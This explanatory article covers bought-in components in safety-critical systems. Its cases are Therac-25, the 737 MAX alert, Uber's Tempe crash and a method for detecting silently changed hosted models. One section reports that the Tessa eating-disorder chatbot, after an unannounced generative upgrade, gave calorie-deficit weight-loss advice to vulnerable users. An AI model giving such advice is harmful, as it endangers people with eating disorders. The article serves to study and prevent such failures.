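# Third-party components and contractors in safety-critical AI systems

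## How AI systems are assembled from other firms' parts, and how a defect gets hidden

Firms that build AI systems rarely make every part themselves. A hospital's diagnostic assistant may use a language model from one company, run on a second company's computers and send its answers through a third company's filter. Makers of driver-assistance systems, warehouse robots and talking toys work in much the same way. Engineers call such a system safety-critical when its failure can cause death, injury or comparable harm. Aviation and medicine have used bought-in parts for decades and have rules for accepting and testing them. AI has fewer such rules, and a neural network is harder to inspect than a pump or a pressure sensor.

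A component is any part of the system that a particular party makes or runs, such as a model, a filter, a sensor, a software library, a hosting service, or a test environment. The supplier is the firm that provides it. A contractor is a supplier paid for work, such as testing or monitoring, rather than for a product. The integrator joins the components into the finished system and puts it into use. The boundaries between components depend partly on the observer. Neumann and Singh, in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, give the example of a content-moderation service, which an outside auditor would count as one component and an insider as several (a model, filters on its output, and queues for human review).

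After an accident, investigators want to know who supplied each part, which defect stayed hidden, who could have found it, and which test or contract term would have revealed it. Many of the answers depend on what the integrator could inspect when it bought the parts.

### What integrators buy, and what they can inspect

The choice of foundation model usually shapes an integrator's other purchases. A foundation model is a large model that its developer trains on broad data and that others adapt to many uses. (EU law uses the term "general-purpose AI model".) Many integrators use a hosted model, which runs on the supplier's or another firm's computers and is accessed over a network. They can read the documentation and run as many test inputs as they can pay for, but they cannot inspect the model itself or its training data, and they cannot be sure that it is still the model they tested. They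 can also lose access. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) describes how Anthropic revoked access to its Claude model without warning for Belo, an Argentine financial-technology start-up. More than 60 accounts lost service, and the firm's only recourse was an online form.

Other integrators download a model and run it in-house, which is possible when the developer publishes the weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The integrator can then keep a fixed copy, so the model doesn't change unexpectedly, and can study internal signals such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next word. But nobody can read weights line by line, as they could source code, and work out what the model will do in a rare situation. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for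 the AI Supply Chain* (2025) adds that someone could tamper with a few weights to little visible effect until, past some threshold, the model behaves very differently. A cryptographic signature lets the buyer confirm that the file is the one the developer released, but not that the model works well. As Neumann and Singh point out, an open model may also sit inside closed software that rewrites its inputs and outputs.

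A safety filter is a separate model or rule set, often bundled with a hosted model, that checks inputs or outputs and blocks harmful ones. Microsoft runs every prompt and answer in its Azure OpenAI service through several classification models, and warns that the design of the customer's application can affect the filtering. Microsoft tells customers to do their own testing. They can test the filter on difficult cases and count what gets through, but they have no access to the classifiers themselves. According to an answer on Microsoft's support forum, customers may add and tune filters, but most need special approval to switch off the default one. An integrator without that approval can't easily tell how the model behaves without the filter. The filter also has its own dependencies and update schedule, as the Coalition for Secure AI notes, so the system may behave differently next month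 even if the integrator has fixed the model version.

The model works with other software tools, including libraries, databases that look up documents for it, and connectors to other programs. The integrator can read the code of open-source tools, but few firms read all of it, and one library usually depends on others. In 2022 attackers uploaded a package called "torchtriton" to a public repository. It passed for a part of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, and collected data from the machines of people who installed it. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), by the British innovation company Plexal and Oxford University's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre, lists this among several attacks that came in through a trusted part.

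Contractors often collect, clean and label the data. A buyer can have its own experts redo a sample of the labels, but it cannot tell from the finished dataset alone why labellers decided doubtful cases as they did, or what was removed during cleaning. It needs records for that, and the Coalition for Secure AI recommends a manifest that gives the exact version and origin of each source and the processing steps that followed.

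Testing and monitoring can also be bought as services. A firm that hires a testing contractor receives a report and, if the contract provides for it, the test cases and logs. It may never see the computers that ran the tests, although evaluation code has weaknesses and dependencies like any other code. Customers can easily misunderstand what a monitoring service covers. Microsoft, for example, monitors its hosted service for signs that a customer is breaking the product terms. A clinic that mistakenly believed this monitoring covered medical errors might well drop plans to monitor for them itself.

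It is hard to say how much integrators know in practice. Plexal and Oxford University's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre surveyed 18 workshop participants from 13 organisations. Of these, 78 per cent reported only limited or partial visibility of their AI supply chain, and 28 per cent said their organisation had changed vendors over trust or compliance. The sample is too small to represent the industry, but the results fit the way the market works, since a firm that buys access to a model over a network is paying partly to avoid dealing with what lies underneath. For some newer systems, even a complete parts list would go out of date at once, because an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by calling on other software, may choose its tools while it runs.

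### Integration failure and masking

An integration failure is a breakdown in how components, or the parties responsible for them, work together. Davis and colleagues take the idea from systems engineering and deliberately include people in it. A mismatch between two programs is an integration failure, and so is a lack of pilot training in countering a fault in new control software.

An AI system can fail even when none of its parts is defective. Neumann and Singh imagine an employee telling a workplace mental-health chatbot that he feels overwhelmed. A database adds his recent messages about deadlines and late nights. A third-party classifier marks the case as a crisis, a language model writes a reply to match, and his momentary stress leads to a formal report. Every component may have performed within its specification, and testing each one separately would have found no fault.

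Masking is a narrower problem, in which a component has a defect and another component, or some arrangement between the firms, keeps people from noticing it. The component that hides the defect may be a safeguard worth having, such as a bumper that stops a warehouse robot when it touches something. But if nobody counts how often the bumper stops the robot, the steering can get worse for months while the accident record stays clean, and a manager who looks at that record may conclude that the bumper is unnecessary.

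Joints between components hide defects in at least five ways (the examples are invented):

- A later safeguard catches the errors until someone removes it. A warehouse takes the bumpers off its robots to save weight, and only then learns that the steering model has been cutting corners all along.
- Each party assumes that the other does the check. A hospital supposes that the vendor tested a dosing model on children's records, while the vendor supposes that hospitals do this before they start.
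- The integrator uses a component outside its conditions of use, the circumstances in which the supplier says it works as claimed. A pedestrian detector sold for daylight streets goes into a mining truck that works nights.
- A component changes after the integrator has accepted it. The supplier of a hosted triage model retrains it, and the model begins to rank chest pain in younger women lower than it did during the clinic's trial.
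- Somebody discards the evidence of error. A bridge-inspection service stores its model's verdict, "no crack", and deletes the photographs.

The usual advice is to run a system-level test, which means testing the assembled system in conditions like those of its real use. This would immediately reveal the mining truck's defect, provided that someone thinks to test at night. It would miss the steering fault, because the robot passes when its bumper is on. To find that fault, engineers have to disconnect the bumper in an empty hall, or at least log every time it trips. For the dosing model, a contract has to state who tests on children's records. For the triage model, the clinic must repeat its acceptance test after each update, which requires knowing when updates happen. No test can recover the deleted photographs. Engineers who write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that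 a system is safe enough for a stated use, try to write down such assumptions before anyone relies on them.

### The Therac-25 and the 737 MAX alert

The two best-documented precedents long predate foundation models, and neither involves machine learning. They are useful because investigators saw the supplier's records as well as those of the integrator or the users, which rarely happens with AI products.

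The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine that massively overdosed six people between 1985 and 1987. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) traces its software to two simpler machines, the Therac-6 and the Therac-20, which its maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had worked on with a French firm, CGR. CGR's staff had extended the Therac-6 software so that the Therac-20 could treat patients with electrons as well as X-rays. For the Therac-25, AECL's engineers again started from the Therac-6 program and borrowed Therac-20 routines for the electron mode, as the agreements between the firms allowed.

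In March 1986, an experienced operator at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray instead of "e" for electron on a radiation therapy machine, then quickly moved the cursor up and corrected it. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, and if an operator edited the prescription fast enough, part of the program could miss the change. The patient should have received 180 rads, but later simulations put the dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, delivered in less than a second. The console showed an underdose and the message "Malfunction 54". The patient died five months later. A second patient at the same centre died in May, three weeks after a similar accident. Engineers from AECL, the manufacturer, had tested the machine for a day after the first accident without reproducing the fault. After the second, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, and the operator reproduced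 it by practising until they could type fast enough.

The Therac-20 had the same error, but nobody knew until Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiation therapy centre in Chicago, heard about the Tyler accidents and looked for it. His centre taught students on its Therac-20. Ever since it acquired the machine, fuses had blown and breakers had tripped whenever a new class arrived, sometimes three times a week, and then the trouble had stopped for months. Borger worked out that beginners make many kinds of mistakes and correct them in unusual ways, and that certain editing sequences coincided with the blown fuses. The error was only a nuisance on the Therac-20 because independent hardware circuits kept the beam from turning on, whereas the Therac-25 relied largely on software for the same protection.

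The Therac-20's blown fuses had been evidence of the error for years, but the people who saw them had no reason to connect them with safety. AECL or CGR could have found the error by logging what tripped the machine's protective circuits, or by running its software with the circuits disconnected and no patient in the room. Without such a test, the long record of harmless use reflected the software and circuits working together, and AECL carried only the software over to the Therac-25. Leveson and Turner conclude that safety is a property of the whole system, not of the software alone, and that heavy use elsewhere doesn't prove software safe in a new machine. Likewise, if a language model has served millions of satisfied users with a filter behind it, that record doesn't show the model is safe without the filter.

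Hospitals could not easily find the fault themselves. In January 1986, staff at a hospital in Yakima, Washington, wrote to AECL about a patient with odd striped burns. AECL replied that neither a malfunction nor operator error could have caused them, and that there had apparently been no similar cases, although patients elsewhere had already suffered overdoses. The hospital also had a letter from the previous September in which AECL claimed that its latest modifications had improved safety by "at least five orders of magnitude". The staff recorded the cause as unknown. In *The Therac-25*, a thirty-year retrospective, Leveson observed that where hardware backups survive, software often controls them. Such backups may lack the independence that made the Therac-20 safe.

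The hidden defect on the Boeing 737 MAX was a missing warning. Two sensors measure the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, and an alert is meant to warn the pilots when the two readings differ by more than ten degrees. Boeing designed the alert to be standard on every MAX, while a separate display of the angle was an optional extra. Collins Aerospace wrote the display software, and in the version that went into service, the alert worked only on aircraft with the optional display.

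Boeing blamed its supplier for the link between the disagreement alert and an optional display. Its May 2019 statement, carried by ASDNews (2019), describes the link as a feature of "the software delivered to Boeing". According to the US House Transportation Committee's 2020 final report on the aircraft, however, Boeing itself required the link in January 2014. In June Boeing's supplier, Collins, noticed that the high-level requirements did not mention the link and asked about it. In November Boeing decided against the link, and in early 2015 Collins delivered versions without it. Boeing then reported a different fault, in which the alert could appear together with a flag meaning that a sensor's data were invalid, which made the comparison meaningless. In July Collins fixed this by having the software check that the optional display was present before showing the alert, which restored the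 link that Boeing had ruled out. Boeing retested the software, found that the flag problem had gone, and closed the matter on 29 July.

The committee took much of this sequence from a letter by Collins's lawyer, an interested party, but the letter cites Boeing's own problem report and review records that the two firms kept jointly. On that evidence, Boeing and Collins share the blame. Collins introduced the defect while fixing another problem, and Boeing checked the fix. Boeing would have found the defect if it had repeated the earlier test of the alert on a display set up without the optional extra. Its tests revealed the defect in August 2017, three months after airlines had begun flying the aircraft, when fewer than 20 per cent of the aircraft had a working alert.

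Boeing's internal review judged that the missing alert did not affect safety, and the company put off the repair until 2020. It told neither the airlines nor the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and its manuals still described an alert that most pilots did not have. It had delivered about 200 such aircraft by October 2018, when a Lion Air MAX crashed and killed 189 people. Both that accident and the Ethiopian Airlines crash of 2019 involved false angle-of-attack data, which set off an automatic flight-control function called MCAS. Boeing and the FAA have both maintained that the alert is not safety-critical, and nobody can show that it would have saved either aircraft. However, the Indonesian investigators concluded that its absence left the Lion Air crew less aware of their situation. The FAA's acting head told the House Transportation Committee that every feature in an approved design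 must work on every aircraft, whether or not it is needed for safety.

### How often audits of AI look at the joints

Aviation authorities require audits of the points where an aircraft's parts come together. An outside auditor follows a recognised standard and tests the whole system for system-level faults. Davis and colleagues investigated whether comparable audits exist for AI. They screened 4,259 documents on AI auditing, about a third of them duplicates, and kept the 58 that focused on the integration of parts.

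The review sorted the audits by the type of connection they examined. Some looked at connections between components of one system, for instance whether patient records pick up formatting errors before they reach a diagnostic model. Others looked at how a system fits its surroundings, such as how doctors use a model's advice when deciding whom to treat first. A last group looked at connections between whole AI systems, as when a commercial language model writes summaries that feed another firm's risk-prediction model. Most purchases of foundation models fall in this last group, where the review found the fewest audits. General-purpose, generative and multi-modal systems accounted for 29.3 per cent of the 58 audits.

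The audits assessed 33 qualities, most often technical performance (69 per cent of documents). Only three qualities were specific to integration. Compatibility, whether the connected parts work together (matching software versions, for example), came up in six documents (10.3 per cent). Completeness, whether a process has all the pieces it needs, came up in five (8.6 per cent), and oversight, whether someone clearly has the authority to decide, in four (6.9 per cent). Some audits presented as examining a system measured only the model inside it. Davis and colleagues cite a melanoma diagnosis audit whose measures, such as sensitivity, covered only the classifier.

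Fewer than 5 per cent referred to an established standard or certification. External vendors took part in 25.9 per cent, where they helped with the audit trail rather than leading. The vendor figure matters most for third-party parts, because an auditor who cannot question the supplier has to infer a bought component's behaviour from outside, as the integrator does.

These figures count publications and don't measure what firms do. The searches date from November 2024 and ran mostly through academic databases, so they miss two years of fast change and any work that companies keep private. The reviewers also left out the texts of technical standards. Nearly two-thirds of the documents only propose a way of auditing, and a proposal may be vague about vendors or standards because nobody has yet tried it on a product. In-house engineers at a careful manufacturer may well be doing better than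 the literature suggests.

Davis and colleagues found that audits of AI systems built from several companies' parts mostly examined the model's technical risks separately from the risks of its use, and that supplier and integrator rarely worked together to trace the whole chain. They attributed much of this to limited access. In one of the few audits to address the problem directly, at the drug company AstraZeneca, outside partners had supplied training data and models, and the company's dependence on them limited what it or its auditors could examine. The EU AI Act tries to address this by requiring written agreements between suppliers and integrators.

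## Uber's test car in Tempe, 2018: two firms' braking systems, one switched off

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving, and the car's factory-fitted Volvo emergency braking system, which could recognise pedestrians, was off. The fullest account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents without assigning blame. Uber and Volvo were parties to the investigation and supplied much of its data.

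The car was a 2017 Volvo XC90 sport utility vehicle. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, the integrator, added its own driving software, eight radars, eleven cameras, and a roof-mounted lidar from Velodyne (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). It removed the third row of seats to make room for the computers. Volvo's factory system, City Safety, warned the driver of a collision ahead and braked if the driver did nothing. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat as the last safeguard, with instructions to keep her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake pedal.

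Whenever the operator engaged Uber's system, the car automatically shut off Volvo's driver-assistance functions. They came back on when a person took over the driving. Only Volvo's passive protections, such as the airbags and seat-belt tensioners, stayed on throughout.

### The last 5.6 seconds

The car was doing about 44 mph in a 45 mph zone when its radar first detected Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before impact and about 350 feet ahead. She was walking from the central reservation on the car's left towards its lane. The car's log gives this sequence:

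| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Stationary and along the left lane by turns |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
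| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision path |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from the likely goal assigned to its class. Each time the class changed, the software discarded the earlier positions and treated the object as new. It therefore kept losing the record of Herzberg's movement, though she had been crossing the road for several seconds. When a classification did last for more than an instant, the assigned goal was wrong, because the software assumed that vehicles and bicycles in a lane would travel along it.

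Classifying Herzberg as a pedestrian might not have been enough either, because Uber's software did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing a road away from a crosswalk. It could still project such a path from a person's measured movement if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian, but it never classified Herzberg as one.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the pedestrian to the right. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the situation met Uber's definition of an emergency because avoiding a collision would take a deceleration of more than 7 metres per second squared (about 0.7 g) or a build-up of braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the software held back its braking for one second while it checked that the hazard was real and gave the operator a chance to take over. Uber called this "action suppression" and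 had introduced it because false alarms could otherwise make the car brake or swerve violently. The car did not sound an alert when the one-second delay began.

When the software's one-second delay on braking ended, 0.2 seconds remained before impact. Uber had designed the software to brake at its maximum allowed force only if doing so would prevent the collision. Braking could no longer prevent it, so the system sounded an alert and began a plan to slow the car gradually. The operator had looked up about a second before impact. She turned the wheel with 0.02 seconds left, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

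The one-second wait is the most startling part of this design, but the limit on how quickly braking could build up also mattered. At 5 metres per second cubed, the brakes need 1.4 seconds to reach the maximum Uber allowed, and the car was 1.2 seconds from impact. Even if the software had started braking at once within its limits, by rough arithmetic the car would still have been going more than 30 mph at impact. To slow down much more, it needed to recognise the danger earlier or brake harder.

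### Why Volvo's braking was off

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical paper from the same investigation, gives two reasons for switching off Volvo's automatic braking, on which Uber and Volvo agreed. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, so each system was likely to misread the other's signals. The car's brake module, which carries out braking commands, also had no rule for which system to follow if both sent a command. According to Streetsblog, Uber officials also said that Volvo had designed the car for a human driver and that building a self-driving system on top of its automatic braking was not feasible at the time.

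A false radar reading could make a car brake hard in moving traffic with another vehicle close behind. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's test vehicles had 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle ran into the back of the test car. The NTSB doesn't say that sudden braking caused any of these, but the record gave Uber good reason to worry about it. Volvo cooperated with Uber, giving it the access it needed to make the switch-off automatic.

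Uber had a sound case against running the two systems together as they stood, but what it ran instead is much harder to defend. After switching off Volvo's emergency braking, Uber relied on its own system, which capped its braking, waited a second, and would not brake hard just to make a crash less severe. The NTSB found that in some respects this system was worse at avoiding collisions than the one it replaced.

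### What the factory system might have done

After the crash, Volvo simulated how an XC90 with its own system switched on would have behaved. Its engineers varied Herzberg's walking speed and crossing angle to produce 20 versions of her movement. In the simulation, the system detected at 50 metres that she was on a collision path, warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact, and began braking 1.4 seconds before impact. Even with no response from the driver, the car avoided her in 17 versions, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

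Volvo's braking would therefore have started only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency, and most of the predicted benefit came from what the car did after that.

The result calls for caution because Volvo had an obvious interest in it, and its model assumed that the sensors worked ideally and that Herzberg walked in a straight line at a constant speed. Uber's car had lacked good sensing that night, although it carried far more sensors than a standard Volvo. The result also appears to exceed City Safety's stated limits. According to the NTSB, the system could avoid or soften collisions with pedestrians at up to 43 mph and could reduce the car's speed by up to 28 mph. Uber's car was going slightly faster than 43 mph at the time, and slowing from there to below 10 mph means losing more than 33 mph. The stated limits may be cautious, but the NTSB doesn't reconcile them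 with the simulation.

Independent physical tests give Volvo's claim some support. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, sent a standard 2017 XC90 at the correct speed towards a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle across a closed course. The car either missed the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. In tests by the European New Car Assessment Programme, a Volvo S90 with the same generation of equipment avoided an adult crossing the road at speeds of up to 37 mph.

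None of these tests used Uber's modified car, which had eight extra radars transmitting on the same frequencies as the Volvo's own. If Uber had left City Safety on, interference might have degraded it or triggered it for no reason, and tests of an unmodified car can't show what would likely have happened. The NTSB was suitably cautious, writing that the factory system "might have prevented or at least mitigated" the crash.

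### The operator as the backup for everything

Uber knew that people cross roads away from crosswalks. It trained its operators to expect them, using motorised dummies on a closed course, and operators told investigators that they met such pedestrians while the software was driving. But the software had no provision for a pedestrian whose goal was to cross away from a crosswalk. Uber's safety argument depended on the operator watching the road, both for these pedestrians and for emergencies in which the software withheld braking.

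Until the autumn of 2017, two people rode in the car. The second sat in the passenger seat and noted anything unusual on a laptop. Uber then fitted a tablet that made note-taking easier and gave both jobs to the driver, which also allowed it to put more cars on the road. Other developers, such as General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two people, according to Fortune (2019). The NTSB pointed out that the driver now had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and no longer had a colleague in the next seat as a reminder to pay attention.

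While the car was moving on public roads that night, the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. She looked there 23 times in the last three minutes. Records from a streaming service show that her account was playing a television programme for the whole trip. She had driven the route 73 times with the software in control, and Uber had given her an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

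The NTSB treats the safety driver's inattention as both a personal failure and a predictable one. Decades of research on pilots, air traffic controllers and industrial operators have found that people monitor automation badly and get worse at noticing failures as failures become rarer, so a human backup gets weaker as the software improves.

Uber already had evidence that its operators were a weak safeguard. A camera in each car faced the operator, and between April 2017 and February 2018 the company caught 18 operators breaking its rule against using phones. It dismissed nine and retrained nine. But it checked the recordings infrequently, usually only after someone had reported a possible infraction, so the 18 cases are a poor measure of how common phone use was. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash.

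The operators may also have masked the software's weakness. Uber's cars had travelled the route about 50,000 times, but, as with the Therac-20, that record reflected the safeguard, in this case the operators, as well as the software. When an operator took over, the tablet had one icon for a potentially hazardous event and another for odd but harmless behaviour by the software. Counting the hazardous takeovers that involved pedestrians would have given Uber some idea of how much the operators were making up for the software's failures. The NTSB doesn't report whether anybody did this.

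The car industry's rules for separately developed components require each firm to write down what it assumes about the rest of the vehicle. Uber's emergency design assumed an attentive operator, and a fairly simple test could have shown what happened without one. Uber could have run the car on a closed course at night with Volvo's braking switched off, moved one of the dummies it already had across the car's path with a bicycle, and told the operator not to react. The NTSB found Uber's risk assessment inadequate and described no test of this kind.

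### What Uber and Arizona had in place

Uber's Advanced Technologies Group employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division, no formal safety plan, and no manager whose sole job was to assess the risk of testing on public roads. The head of operations, who had no background in safety management, did that work in addition to other duties. Uber had a drug-testing policy but applied it sporadically, and nobody tested Vasquez even after the crash. The NTSB found no evidence that she was impaired, but it cites the failure to test her as a sign of how the company treated its own rules.

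The board named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. It said Uber had contributed to the crash through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators, and a failure to deal with their complacency, all of which it traced to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors it listed were Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and insufficient oversight by Arizona's transportation department. Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice-chairman, called the crash "predictable and avoidable" in a separate statement.

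Arizona's rules rested on much the same assumption as Uber's design. Under the governor's order of 1 March 2018, companies testing cars with nobody inside had to declare in writing that the cars met a few basic conditions, but the state had no process for checking this. Companies that kept a person in the car only had to obey ordinary traffic and vehicle laws. Uber always had an operator on board, so it never filed anything. The governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash, but when the NTSB reported in late 2019, other companies could still test in Arizona just as Uber had.

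The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets minimum standards for new vehicles. These did not require automatic emergency braking, so the XC90 complied whether City Safety was on or off. NHTSA also invited developers of self-driving cars to submit their own safety assessments, but did not evaluate the ones it received. By the time of the NTSB's report, 16 developers had submitted one, while 62 held permits to test in California. The NTSB made no recommendations to Volvo, but recommended that NHTSA require and evaluate these assessments, and that Arizona require developers to apply for permission to test and submit a plan for handling inattentive operators.

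Pennsylvania had already issued guidance in July 2018 asking companies testing above 25 mph to put a second person in the front or give a lone operator enhanced training. Officials said the Tempe crash had significantly influenced the guidance. Applying for a permit was voluntary, but all six companies testing in the state applied, and officials asked each one for more information before approving it.

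### Who answered for the death

Prosecutors declined to bring criminal charges against Uber. The company quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to the Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and was sentenced to three years of supervised probation.

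At the sentencing hearing, the prosecution and defence disagreed about how much Vasquez was to blame. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that the prosecutor told the judge she had had one job, to keep her eyes on the road. Her lawyer replied that once Uber had put her in the car without a second employee, a crash was not a matter of "if but when". The defence also maintained that she had been looking at an Uber messaging program on her work phone while the television programme played on her own phone on the passenger seat. She had earlier told the NTSB that she was using the tablet, but the tablet's data contradict this.

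It is less certain that an attentive driver would have saved Herzberg than the NTSB's finding of probable cause may suggest. The NTSB calculated that such a driver would have had between two and four seconds to notice her and start to respond, and would likely have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Part of the evidence was a night-time test in which a police officer, driving towards the crash site at 5 mph, could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away, but an officer in such a test knows there is someone to look for. A commentary on the website Visual Expert accepts almost all of the NTSB's report but argues that some normal drivers would also have hit Herzberg, and that prosecutors should not have charged Vasquez. Even on that view, Herzberg would have had a better chance if Vasquez had been watching the road.

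### How Uber and Volvo divided the work afterwards

Uber resumed testing in December 2018, nine months after the crash, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking now stayed on while Uber's software drove. To let the two systems run together, Uber had moved its radars to a different frequency, and the two firms had agreed on priorities for when both systems ordered the car to brake.

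Uber also removed the one-second wait, let braking build up four times as fast, and allowed the software to brake to soften a crash it could not prevent. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object, and could predict that a pedestrian would cross mid-block. Uber ran the Tempe sensor data through its September 2018 software and reported that the car would have begun braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Uber ran this simulation itself, already knowing which case the software had to handle. It said the changes had not led to more false alarms, but it had tested them only at low speed.

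A second person returned to the front seat, and a new camera sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds. Uber remained responsible for the driving and for the people supervising it, while Volvo's braking worked as a partly independent check on both. Uber's software may sometimes take priority over Volvo's braking, so how independent the check is depends on the rule for choosing between them. The NTSB said the choice varies with the circumstances but did not publish the rule.

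## When the supplier changes the model: the Tessa helpline chatbot and tests of hosted models

On 30 May 2023, the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, took its chatbot Tessa offline because it had given people weight-loss advice. Tessa was meant to help prevent eating disorders, and the psychologists who designed it had limited it to prewritten replies. Cass, the company that ran it, had since added a feature that could compose new ones. NEDA, the psychologists and Cass disagree about who knew of the change. The fullest account, Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), quotes all three.

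Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a clinical psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis, helped lead the team that built and studied Tessa with funding from NEDA. Cass, a company that specialises in mental-health chatbots, operated Tessa free of charge. The chatbot had been open to the public since February 2022, according to Entrepreneur. NEDA was the integrator, although it ran none of the software. In March 2023 its chief executive, Liz Thompson, told volunteers that the charity was closing its staffed helpline and moving towards automated help through Tessa. She later said the two decisions were separate.

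Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, tried Tessa that May. When she asked how it supported people with eating disorders, it offered tips on "healthy eating habits". When she asked for details, it replied that she could lose one to two pounds a week and should eat no more than 2,000 calories a day, with a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000. Dieters often get this advice, but it can worsen an eating disorder. Alexis Conason, a psychologist in the field, got similar answers. NEDA at first dismissed the complaint, according to *NEDA Suspends AI Chatbot for Giving Harmful Eating Disorder Advice*, but it shut Tessa down within 24 hours of receiving Maxwell's screenshots.

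### Who knew that Tessa had changed

Michiel Rauws, Cass's founder, told reporters that the company had upgraded its systems in 2022 and added an "enhanced question and answer feature" that used generative AI. He said NEDA's contract covered this. Thompson replied that Cass had never told NEDA about the changes and that NEDA would not have approved them. NEDA said in a statement to Cheddar News that the arrangement had left "zero opportunity for generative programming". Fitzsimmons-Craft said her team had chosen prewritten replies because it judged AI was not ready for these patients. Michigan Public doesn't report whether Cass told her about the upgrade.

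Nobody has published the contract, so outsiders can't know whose reading of it is right. Even if Rauws's reading is correct, a customer can't tell from a clause that permits upgrades whether one has taken place.

An earlier warning came in October 2022, when Monika Ostroff, who runs another eating-disorder organisation, sent NEDA screenshots in which Tessa told her to replace "unhealthy" snacks such as crisps with fruit. Rauws said this advice came from Tessa's prewritten script, not generative AI. Fitzsimmons-Craft said her team had not written it. If both are right, somebody had also edited the script after the researchers finished with it. Rauws said the generative feature did produce another unsuitable answer, in early 2023, which NEDA reported and Cass dealt with. Thompson said she didn't know which incident he meant. If Rauws is right, somebody at NEDA had seen the new feature's output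 months before Maxwell did, perhaps without realising what had produced it.

The researchers had studied a version of Tessa whose replies a clinician could all read in advance. Once Cass's feature could write its own replies, neither that review nor the study's results applied to what users were getting. Entrepreneur's report of the complaints, which drew on WIRED, still called Tessa a chatbot that did not use generative AI.

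NEDA could have caught the change without Cass's help. A chatbot restricted to prewritten replies can't produce a sentence that isn't in its script. If someone at the charity had sent Tessa a few dozen questions a week and compared the answers with the approved list, a single unlisted reply would have proved that the product had changed. The comparison would also have caught the snack advice, whoever wrote it.

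### A statistical test for a changed model

That check doesn't work for a language model, which picks its words partly at random and may answer the same question differently each time. An integrator has to compare many answers from before a suspected change with many from after it. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this comparison as a standard statistical problem. The tester collects one set of answers from a reference, such as a developer's published weights or the same hosted model at an earlier date, and a second set from the current hosted model, using the same prompts and settings. The tester then assesses whether one model could plausibly have produced both sets.

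Their statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), needs a score for how alike two answers are. Gao and colleagues lined up two answers to the same prompt and counted the positions at which both had the same token, a word or piece of a word. They then computed:

MMD = (average similarity between two reference answers) + (average similarity between two answers from the hosted model) − 2 × (average similarity between a reference answer and a hosted one)

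If one model wrote all the answers, the three averages are about equal and the MMD is close to zero. If pairs of reference answers match at 24 per cent of positions, pairs of hosted answers at 28 per cent, and mixed pairs at 18 per cent, the MMD is 0.24 + 0.28 − 0.36 = 0.16. The tester can check whether chance could explain a gap that large by randomly splitting all the answers into two groups, recomputing the MMD, and repeating this many times. If the original MMD is larger than nearly all the recomputed ones, the models probably differ.

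Matching by position is crude, since one extra word early in an answer shifts everything after it, but it found more changes with few samples than the subtler comparisons the team tried. In the main experiments, models continued 25 snippets of Wikipedia text in five languages, ten times each, for up to 50 tokens, giving 250 answers per side. The team tested for quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision to save money, and watermarking, which biases word choice so that the text is traceable. A host might make either change without telling customers. With false alarms held to 5 per cent, the test's median statistical power, the probability of detecting a difference that exists, was 77.4 per cent. It did much worse when the only change was from 32-bit to 16-bit weights.

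It also detected fine-tuning (further training on new data) more than half the time, even after a single pass through 1,000 examples. This worked when the new examples were code and the test prompts were Wikipedia text, so integrators' own tests may reveal changes that a supplier made for other customers. When the team swapped one model for another, the test nearly always detected the swap, except within Meta's Llama family, where power fell to about 75 per cent for some pairs.

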